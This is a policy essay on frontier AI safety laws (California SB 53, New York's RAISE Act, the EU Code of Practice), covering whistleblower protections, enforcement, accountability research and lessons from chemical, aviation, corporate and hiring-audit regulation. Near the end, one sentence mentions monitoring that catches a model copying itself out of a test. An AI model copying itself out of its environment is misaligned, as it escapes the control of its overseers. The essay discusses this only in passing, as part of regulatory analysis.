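The bill would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. That is 0.45% of revenue for a company with $20 billion, but more than the $20 million the biology company gained by skipping the delay. A senior officer's certification would probably cover the accuracy of the filings more than the wisdom of a release, but an executive who has to sign might ask harder questions before doing so. A "safety audit" could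 examine either adherence or reasoning, depending on the standard the final law set for auditors.

### Employees who report problems

Outside reviewers may never learn about a rejected warning unless an employee tells them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. OES is not on this list, although it receives the incident reports. Illinois includes its equivalent agency on its own list.

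Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and they must share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. At the biology company, the head of safety clearly qualifies. An engineer who builds the filters probably does, because her work addresses the risk. A sales manager probably doesn't, even after hearing the chief executive promise a customer that testing will not delay the launch. A tester at an outside firm probably doesn't either, because he is not the developer's employee.

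California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves, partly fills the gap. If the sales manager reported that the company had broken its framework, that law could protect her because she would be reporting a violation. She would have less protection if she reported only that the release was dangerous, because SB 53 does not prohibit dangerous releases and her report might not concern a violation.

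If a qualifying employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also recover her lawyers' fees and ask the court for a temporary order against the retaliation.

New York's general labour law is broader in some respects. It protects former employees and individual contractors and covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law forbids the conduct. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers former workers and contractors and applies to reports of breaches of the AI Act.

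### The enforcement record

There was still little public record of enforcement in December 2026. In California, the best-known accusation concerns OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the attorney general declined to say whether there was an investigation. From January 2027, OES and the attorney general must produce reports that should give the first official account of incidents and employees' complaints. Neither office has to list investigations of companies that ignored their frameworks.

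New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January 1, 2027. The state has opened its registration portal, but a spokesperson declined to say how it would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers. Illinois will have no mandatory audits to review before 2028.

The AI Office acted sooner, asking companies for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its powers. Such requests are an early step. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with a company and let it respond before imposing a fine, so even a strong case could take a long time. Requests can still improve a review, because a company may find that it has no good explanation for its safety margin when it has to give one to an official.

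### Whether federal law could replace the states' rules

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order did not repeal any state law, which a president cannot do alone. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted.

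Congress could pass a law overriding the states' rules. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards instead of 50 sets of rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The attorneys general replied that blocking state laws before Congress had written national ones risked "disastrous consequences". James led their campaign with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire.

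In the summer of 2026, the National Law Review identified the FRONTIER Act as the main bill. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the House on July 23. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a uniform national standard. The bill and a discussion draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, were still pending in early August. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with how to regulate advanced AI.

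If Congress adopted a single standard, its wording would determine how much review states could still do. A law that overrode only the states' documentation duties might still let their attorneys general sue over misleading statements, while a broader one could end state enforcement of companies' frameworks. Illinois has prepared for a less drastic outcome by letting developers follow designated federal rules instead of its own act, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's.

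## Why having to give reasons might change a decision

Regulators will probably never challenge most of the reasons companies give for releasing models. A duty to write reasons could still improve release decisions if it changed how people inside the company thought before deciding. Legal theory suggests one way this could happen, and psychologists have tested another in the laboratory, with mixed results.

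### How a reason commits its author

In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If a parent says "You can't go out, because it's a school night," the reason also applies to every other school night. Schauer thought that giving a reason therefore commits the speaker, though not absolutely, to deciding later cases the same way if the reason covers them. A jury avoids this commitment by returning a verdict without reasons.

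Suppose the company with the biology model writes:

> We are releasing the model because our monitoring team blocks every new method of defeating the filters within 24 hours.

This would also cover a successor that could guide an untrained person through an entire pathogen project, although an attacker could learn far more from the successor in 24 hours. When the company wants to release the successor, it will have to rely on the same reason, explain why 24 hours is now too long, or admit that its first explanation was incomplete. Somebody who noticed the problem while drafting might write instead:

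> We are releasing the model because our monitoring team blocks every new method within 24 hours, and in our trials untrained people needed at least two weeks with the unfiltered model to complete one dangerous step.

The company can write this sentence honestly only if it has run the trials, so the duty to give reasons may have changed what it knew before it decided. The company must also repeat the trials for the successor. If untrained people then need only six hours, the company's own reason counts against releasing the successor.

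Similarly, OpenAI applied cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out the danger, and that reason arguably also applied to the disputed safeguards against misalignment. Critics could make this argument only because OpenAI had published its reason.

A company can escape the commitment more easily than a judge can. Lawyers quote a judge's reasons in the next case, and a higher court can reverse a judge who ignores those reasons. None of the three instruments makes a company's reasons a precedent for its later releases, although the AI Office can compare one Model Report with the next. A company can also choose a reason too vague to commit it to anything, such as "the benefits outweigh the risks", or one so narrow that it applies to only one model.

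The commitment can also make later decisions more lenient. Once the biology company accepts 24-hour gaps, its product team will cite that decision whenever the safety team asks for 12-hour gaps.

### Thinking before and after taking a position

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to somebody else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed how it affects judgment in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn they will be accountable before they form an opinion, do not know the audience's views, and expect questions about how they reached their judgment, not only about how it turned out. The audience should also care about accuracy, know the subject reasonably well and have a legitimate reason to ask.

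The audience's views matter because agreeing with them is easier than thinking the decision through. Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, gives the example of managers who have to defend performance ratings to the employees they rate. The employees obviously want high ratings, and the managers tend to give them.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested the effects of audience and of whether people write down their thoughts before or after taking a position. The study asked 325 participants about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to remain anonymous, while others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or somebody whose views they did not know. Half the groups wrote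 down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and the other half stated a position first.

Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, one who recognised two sides scored 3, and one who explained how the two sides related scored 5 or more. The average scores were:

| Expected audience | Wrote thoughts first | Took a position first |
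|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Somebody with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face a stranger made people's thinking more complex if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and less complex if they did so afterwards. Taking a position first made little difference to people who expected to remain anonymous. Participants who had taken a position and expected to face someone became defensive and spent their effort on reasons why they were right. Those who wrote first and knew the audience's views shifted towards those views. On a 7-point scale of liberalism, they averaged 5.5 when they expected a liberal audience, 4.4 when they expected a conservative one, and 4.8 when they expected no audience.

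Even the best group averaged only 2.05, so a typical participant still did not fully recognise a second side. The study measured complexity, not accuracy, and a complex justification for releasing a dangerous model is still wrong. It also did not test what happens when people learn late that they must defend an opinion, because everyone who expected to defend one knew this before taking a position. An earlier experiment by Tetlock did test this. According to Sluga, it found that accountability stopped people from giving too much weight to the first evidence they saw, but only if they learned of it before they began evaluating the evidence.

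### Judging the process or the result

A company that has spent two years on a model may continue even when the evidence favors stopping. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of getting decision-makers to abandon a losing course of action. The most effective were making bad outcomes less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging people by how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

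Other experiments also favoured accountability for process. The review *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites studies in which this kind of accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and estimate probabilities better. The usual explanation is that people who fear punishment for a bad result become anxious and rigid, while those who expect questions about their method know that using a sound one will protect them.

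The same review describes exceptions that may matter for release decisions. Accountability for outcomes did better on tasks where people had to judge many factors as a whole, as they often do when deciding whether to release a model. In another study, having to justify their procedures made people more prone to the decoy effect, in which an obviously inferior option makes a similar one look better. If a memo compared a public release with filters, a public release without them and a release to vetted laboratories, just including the second option might make the first look cautious.

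FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Simonson and Staw's study, and it failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported two experiments in 2021. The first followed the original procedure as closely as possible, and the second put participants under stronger accountability. Neither found that accountability for process or outcomes affected how far people persisted with a losing project.

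*Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) reports a similar result for a different bias. An earlier study had reported that accountability reduced people's irrational tendency to avoid losses. Three new experiments found no such effect, and the last of them closely copied the original with almost twice as many participants. A statistical test substantially supported the conclusion that accountability made no difference.

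Neither set of replications tested whether people think less carefully after taking a position, and the 2021 attempt was about accountability, not minimum targets. But the failures to replicate are a good reason not to expect a large benefit from asking executives to explain their methods.

Judging AI companies by outcomes alone would not work either, because catastrophes are rare. A reckless company could release ten dangerous models without a disaster and appear to have good judgment. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses a similar difficulty in judging intelligence analysts. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the danger, the warning can look mistaken. Similarly, nobody may ever learn whether a model a company held back would have caused harm.

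Some of a company's predictions can be checked, however. If the biology company expects its model to gain 3 points within six months and the model gains 9, the company has learned something about its judgment without a disaster. A reviewer could likewise check the Code's forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. But companies might respond by making forecasts that are easy to meet. Tetlock and Mellers recount how division managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on annual earnings growth, timed shipments to produce that growth.

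### How the legal duties compare

The legal duties meet some of the conditions under which accountability improved thinking in the laboratory:

| Condition | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| People write their reasons before they commit themselves | Not required; a company can justify a framework change up to 30 days later | Partly; a company justifies its risk limits in advance, but can write its reasons for proceeding after deciding |
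| They do not know the reader's views | Partly; readers include the public, competitors and prosecutors | Partly, and probably less as the AI Office gains a record |
| The reader asks how they decided | Only partly | Yes |
| The person who decides also gives the reasons | Not required | Not required |

Companies know about these duties long before they decide anything, but the 1989 experiment suggests that this may not help if they take a position before they write. The biology company may have announced a launch date and promised the model to customers months before anyone starts the Model Report. Its staff would then resemble the participants who took a position first. The Code's acceptance criteria have a better chance of improving judgment, because a company can justify a 70% limit before it knows that its new model scored 62%.

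The defensive response is likely to be strongest when a company has to admit that its reasons have failed, as the Code requires when it updates a Model Report. The failure conditions in the original report could weaken that response. They resemble the minimum targets that Simonson and Staw found effective, because the company decides what would change its mind before it has a released model to defend. Simonson and Staw's first technique, making bad outcomes less threatening, fits less well with laws under which an honest account of a failure can become evidence for a penalty.

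Some readers' views are easy to guess. The AI Office will presumably favour caution, and a company might adopt a larger margin simply to please it. The public may benefit even if nobody at the company thinks more carefully, but the benefit may not last. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and snap back when the audience disappears. A company that had adopted an 11-point margin only to please the AI Office might use 7 points for an internal model that the Office was unlikely to ask about.

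Companies might think harder if they couldn't predict what a reviewer would accept, but that would be unfair to companies that can be fined, because they need to know what the law expects. The AI Office could publish the questions it will ask, but not answers it will always accept. For instance, it might tell companies to explain how they allowed for under-elicitation without saying that an allowance of 11 points is enough.

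In these experiments, the person who made the judgment was also the one who would have to explain it. At a company, engineers may run the tests, a committee may recommend a release, the chief executive may approve it, and a lawyer may write the reasons. The lawyer may see the weaknesses in the argument too late to change the decision, while the chief executive never has to defend it. A company could avoid this by asking the chief executive to write a one-page argument before the committee meets and letting the lawyer edit it only for confidentiality. The officer's certification in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would also involve an executive, but signing a finished document requires much less thought than writing one.

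### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in the 1989 experiment could change their minds about the death penalty without losing anything. The biology company would lose $20 million in sales by waiting two weeks, and some employees might lose bonuses or their jobs. The experiment therefore can't show whether a duty to explain would outweigh such pressure.

The limited evidence on higher stakes is discouraging. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. A product manager who fears dismissal and expects hostile questions from a regulator is in a similar position, and may defend the release more fiercely because somebody is checking it.

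Professionals may also respond to accountability differently from laboratory volunteers. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An AI company's safety staff answer to their managers every day and to the AI Office only occasionally, so the managers' views may matter more.

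Patil and colleagues also warn that accountability may encourage companies to follow accepted methods even when those methods are defective. In most of the process experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Companies usually know which methods are accepted. If every competitor relies on the same pathogen test, the biology company can defend using it more easily than using a better test that nobody recognises.

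Tone may also have influenced the experiments' results. Patil and colleagues point out that "we ask that you explain" and "you will be required to explain" send different messages, and that participants accountable for their process often received the friendlier treatment, so they might have thought better because they felt respected. A statutory duty backed by fines sounds more like the second message.

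Sluga defends laboratory work against the complaint that it is artificial, on the grounds that researchers can use it to test arrangements that organisations might later adopt. Researchers could, for example, give teams a simulated release decision with bonuses for launching on time, and have some write their reasons before seeing the test results and others afterwards. Observing teams would also show an effect that experiments on individuals miss. Even if having to write reasons does not change the chief executive's mind, it could give the head of safety a chance to object while there is still time to delay the release.

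## What happened when other industries had to document their safety judgments

Factories, aircraft manufacturers, company boards and employers have had to document their judgments when money, and sometimes lives, were at stake, whereas laboratory volunteers risk little when they change their minds. The best evidence comes from American laws on toxic chemicals, because a researcher could compare plants that had to write plans with plants that did not.

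### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

In the early 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade, an environmental group looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how industry negotiated a planning law instead. The Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse how those chemicals move through their plants and to write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan.

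The act does not require a firm to carry out its plan or meet any target. The plans also stay confidential (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003, *Management-Based Regulation*), so neighbours cannot use them to pressure a plant. On paper, this duty is much weaker than SB 53's, which requires a developer to publish its framework and follow it.

Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. The study compared plants in states with and without planning laws, so that a nationwide trend towards cleaner plants would not be mistaken for an effect of the laws. Plants that had to plan reduced their total toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means using less of a chemical instead of capturing the waste.

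The design has two weaknesses. States chose whether to adopt these laws, and those with strong environmental movements may have pressed their plants in other ways at the same time. The plants also reported their own releases. A rival study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that studies its chemicals for the first time may discover leaks it had never counted, so its reported releases may rise even as its actual releases fall.

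*The Impact of Pollution Prevention* estimates how much source reduction achieves, using records of 370,000 projects. It compares the chemical each project targeted with other chemicals at the same plant, and with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. An average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in the year the plant carried it out. The effect of a planning law depends on how many extra projects it prompts. If it led one plant in five to carry out one more project, releases of the targeted chemicals would fall by about 2% to 3% across all the plants, assuming they were of similar size.

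Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of Massachusetts plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects identified in their plans. This is limited evidence of the law's effect, because a plant that completed one project out of ten would count, and some plants would have made the same changes without a law.

These gains may also shrink with time. A plant's first plan will probably find the cheapest savings, so its fifth may find very few. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* considered four empirical studies and concluded that requiring or encouraging better management can improve environmental results, but not significantly or reliably enough to be society's main form of environmental protection.

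### When planning duties suit a problem

Coglianese and Lazer explain why a law without any duty to act could still work. A government can prescribe a technology if firms are alike and their methods change slowly, and it can set a limit on harm if it can measure the harm cheaply. The case for planning duties is strongest when neither condition holds. Frontier AI meets neither condition because, although only a few companies build these models, their methods change within months, and no instrument can measure the chance of a catastrophe.

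In their model, the firm weighs the cost of planning, C, against its own payoff from carrying out the plan, M. The firm does not know M until it has planned, so it has to rely on an expected value, E(M). It will plan voluntarily if E(M) is greater than C, and it will carry out the plan voluntarily if M turns out to be positive.

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce |
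|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

The Massachusetts law relies on the mechanism in the second row. A plant manager may doubt that a study of solvent use is worth the trouble, but when the law requires one, she may find that the plant throws away much of the solvent it buys. She can then save money by using less, so no inspector needs to make her do it.

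Release decisions are usually harder. For the company with the biology model, two more weeks of testing would mean lost sales, so M is negative, and the company will follow its plan only if it expects a penalty larger than that loss. Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row of the table is probably the most common. It is also the most demanding for the regulator, who has to judge both the plan and what the firm does with it.

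Enforcing plans can discourage planning. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so E(M) is $100,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem that the government will force the firm to fix for $2 million:

E(M) = 10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm is now better off not looking for problems. An AI company that must act on whatever its tests reveal has a similar reason to run fewer tests, unless the law also requires the tests. SB 53 does not directly require them for internal use.

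American food-safety rules require processors to identify the hazards in their production, choose where to control them, set their own limits and keep records. In the first years of these rules, the Food and Drug Administration could not keep up with inspections. It inspected fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

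Meat and poultry plants always had inspectors on site, but many lacked the expertise to judge the design of a plant's safety plan. They might see that a plant kept its cold store at the temperature in its plan but be unable to tell whether that temperature was low enough. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review all the plans in their areas. An attorney general who checks an AI developer against its own framework is in much the same position as these inspectors.

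Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm has little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors would probably never find, especially if it is expensive to fix. Planning duties are meant to make use of the firm's superior knowledge, but the firm can use that same knowledge to judge which hazards it can leave out without being caught.

### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. For an oil platform, the main claim might be that the crew would survive a gas leak. The supporting claims might be that detectors notice a leak within seconds, that the fire walls hold for two hours, and that the crew can breathe in the shelter for that long. The evidence would be test results, drawings and drill records. A reader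 can then see which supporting claim has weak evidence and ask whether the main claim would still hold if that one were false.

The format is also risky because its writers know the conclusion before they begin. They may simply collect evidence for it, as people in the accountability experiments did after taking a position.

Britain's armed forces introduced safety cases for their aircraft in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 the government published *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, according to the Business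 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. The one he examined missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard at the centre of the inquiry. Even a reader who knew nothing about fuel systems could have counted the unfinished entries and seen that the document could not support its conclusion.

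The people involved in documenting the Nimrod's safety assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints Haddon-Cave's finding that this assumption turned the work into a "tickbox" exercise. The consultancy fees exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

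Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, described a wider culture of "paper safety" in the military. He criticised safety cases for their length and obscure language, routine outsourcing, the lack of input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that looked only at process. His inquiry recommended calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers rather than reassurance. It also recommended that they be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by people who knew the equipment. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he told the offshore industry that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

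The Nimrod crash shows that a safety case can fail completely, but not how often safety cases fail. Investigators study an aircraft's safety case after it crashes, but nobody investigates a flight that landed safely because an engineer found a fault while writing the safety case.

Offshore oil is the usual example of success. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and regulations requiring one followed in 1992. An operator may not run an installation until Britain's safety regulator accepts its safety case, whereas the AI Office has no such power to approve a model before its release.

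No accident on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed as many people, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. After the disaster, operators also fitted new shut-off valves to their pipelines, and the government gave offshore safety to a different regulator. Disasters on this scale are also rare. If they happened once every 40 years on average without safety cases, there would still be a 47% chance of having none in 30 years. Safety cases may well have saved lives by preventing smaller accidents, but the absence of another Piper Alpha cannot show this.

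In his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, Cullen described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", according to Human Factors 101.

### Explaining departures from the UK's board code

Since the early 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a code on how boards should work or explain why they have not. The code recommends, for instance, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. A company may combine the two jobs, but it must give shareholders its reasons. This "comply or explain" rule is one of the longest-running duties on private-sector companies to give reasons for their decisions.

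Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period. Companies that departed from the code, however, frequently gave standard explanations, and the study found problems with monitoring and enforcement. A standard explanation might read:

> The board believes that its present structure is appropriate for the company's circumstances.

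Hundreds of companies could publish this sentence without changing a word. A more useful one would read:

> Our chief executive has also chaired the board since March, when the previous chair died. We expect to appoint a new chair by December. Until then, the senior independent director will lead all discussions of executive pay.

Shareholders could disagree with this explanation and check in January whether the company had kept its word, but they could do neither with the first explanation.

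By 2014, few companies had many departures from the code to explain. *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’* (Hinks, 2015) reports that 94% of companies that year complied with all of the code's provisions or all but one or two. The figure comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the code. It groups full compliance with near compliance, so a company that combined the jobs of chair and chief executive could still be among the 94%. It also does not measure the quality of the explanations, which the FRC announced in 2015 it would scrutinise.

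The FRC's chairman, Win Bischoff, argued that the flexible rule had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. High compliance gives his argument some support, but a company may also comply because it is easier than explaining, even when a different arrangement would suit it better. Neither the compliance figures nor the study of explanations shows whether boards made better decisions.

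AI developers under SB 53 have no equivalent of the British code. They explain changes to a standard they wrote themselves, whereas a British company must explain departures from a standard written by others, and shareholders can compare it with hundreds of companies that follow the same standard. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the British model where it sets an outside standard. For example, it expects independent evaluators to test a model and requires a justification if none did.

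### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to commission a yearly independent audit for bias by race and sex, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid using a tool that performs badly in its audit. Like the AI safety laws, it relies mainly on disclosure.

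In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents, searching as a job applicant might. They found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the software's output as one factor among several, and then publish nothing. If only 10% of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covered, the 18 audits would account for almost half of those employers. If 80% did, the 18 would account for less than 6%. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that ignored the law from one that the law does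 not cover. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, and see a lesson for legislators about how much discretion to give the companies they regulate.

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits of hiring tools. They note that critics, including some of the auditors, do not consider these audits full evaluations of the tools.

The city's enforcement did not make up for the law's gaps. In a December 2025 report covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Applicants most needed help from the city's consumer and worker protection department when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. The Comptroller explained in an announcement, which the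 local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, that the department had trouble finding breaches in those cases.

State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor. The employers' discretion was therefore only part of the problem, since the auditors apparently found much more by looking more closely at the same kind of public information. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

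### Bad incentives or empty symbols

Coglianese and Lazer argue that firms produce empty documents when real planning would cost them money and nobody is likely to catch them. The remedy is a regulator that checks more often, understands more of what it reads, and can impose larger penalties.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered a different explanation, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). She studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying how to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Some of these changes helped workers and others did little. But personnel managers and lawyers came to treat the procedures as compliance in themselves, and judges gradually did the same, often without asking whether the procedures worked. Companies had in effect helped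 define what the law required of them. Sociologists call it symbolic compliance when a company shows the visible signs of following a law but does not achieve the law's purpose.

More inspections should help if incentives are the problem, but they may make matters worse if Edelman is right, because inspectors look for the same symbols that companies have learned to produce. A regulator with more staff could check more policies without ever asking whether they had prevented any harm.

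The toxic-chemical laws fit the incentive theory well, since plants could save money by acting on what they learned. Local Law 144 also fits it well, because a bad audit could embarrass an employer or help someone sue it, while the city rarely noticed a missing audit.

The Nimrod safety case is harder to explain by incentives alone, because nobody at the Ministry of Defence gained from a fire that killed 14 people. The project team did not expect to find anything serious, so it treated the safety case as a task to complete, and an independent adviser failed to stop this. Edelman's theory better explains how intelligent people could accept a document with so many unfinished entries as evidence of safety. Both mechanisms may be at work in standard explanations to shareholders, which take little effort to write and persist as long as investors accept them.

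The Code's definition of best practice depends on what providers accept, which leaves some room for the process that Edelman described. If every company's Model Report soon contained the same paragraph on safety margins, the AI Office might come to treat that paragraph as the standard for a good justification.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Four cases cannot isolate a single cause, particularly when the evidence ranges from a comparison of 31,000 plants to an inquiry into one crash. But they differ in ways that matter for AI:

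| Case | Was it clear who owed a document? | Did the authors gain by acting on what they found? | Could the reader judge the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts chemical plans | Yes, from the quantity of chemicals used | Often | Yes, a state-authorised planner certified each plan |
| Nimrod safety case | Yes | Yes, but they did not expect to find anything | Yes, but the review failed |
| UK board code | Yes, companies listed in London | Sometimes | Shareholders could, if the explanation was specific |
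| Local Law 144 | No, it depended on how the employer used the tool | Rarely | Partly, but most employers published nothing |

Massachusetts succeeded without publishing the plans or enforcing them, so publicity and penalties are not always necessary. But for the plants, the safer choice was frequently the cheaper one, which often isn't true for AI companies. It may be true of some of their decisions. For example, monitoring that catches a model copying itself out of a test also protects the company's secrets, so a duty to study the problem might be enough to persuade the company to pay for monitoring. Delaying a popular product by two weeks offers no comparable saving, so the regulator would have to apply more pressure.

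It also helps if a company cannot decide for itself whether the duty applies. Officials can check the computing and revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act against records, as they can with the chemical quantities in Massachusetts. But the company is the first to judge whether its internal use is "extensive" or a change to its framework is "material", which makes these terms more like the definition in Local Law 144.

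The Nimrod safety case was written by people who were too far from the aircraft's daily operation and too sure of their conclusion. A Massachusetts planner, by comparison, had to look at what a particular plant did with its chemicals. An AI company would come closer to the Massachusetts approach if the engineers who attacked a model's filters wrote the section on how the filters might fail, and if a reviewer began by checking how many of the listed risks the company had left unresolved.

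Bennear could test the planning laws only because plants separately reported how many pounds of chemicals they had released. Nobody can count the catastrophes a framework has prevented, but regulators could collect data on smaller things, such as how long gaps in a model's filters go unfixed or how much its scores rise after release. A researcher could then compare companies before and after a new duty took effect. Without such data, most studies of these laws will have to measure what companies write.

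## What AI companies' documents show so far

Researchers have begun to measure what AI companies write about safety. Their work bears on whether the new laws lead companies to publish more, explain their reasoning in ways outsiders can check, or make different decisions. The company with the biology model could lengthen its transparency report from two pages to forty without telling readers how its earlier models' scores rose after further testing. If it published those scores, readers could see that 62% was probably too low, but the company might still release the model to everyone.

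### What companies had already published

*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance examples, reproduces a finding in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The legislature objected that not all developers reported consistently and sufficiently. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the act made the company publish it.

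At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another first scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. A firm promise usually scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

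Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark is demanding, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But its difficulty only partly explains the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

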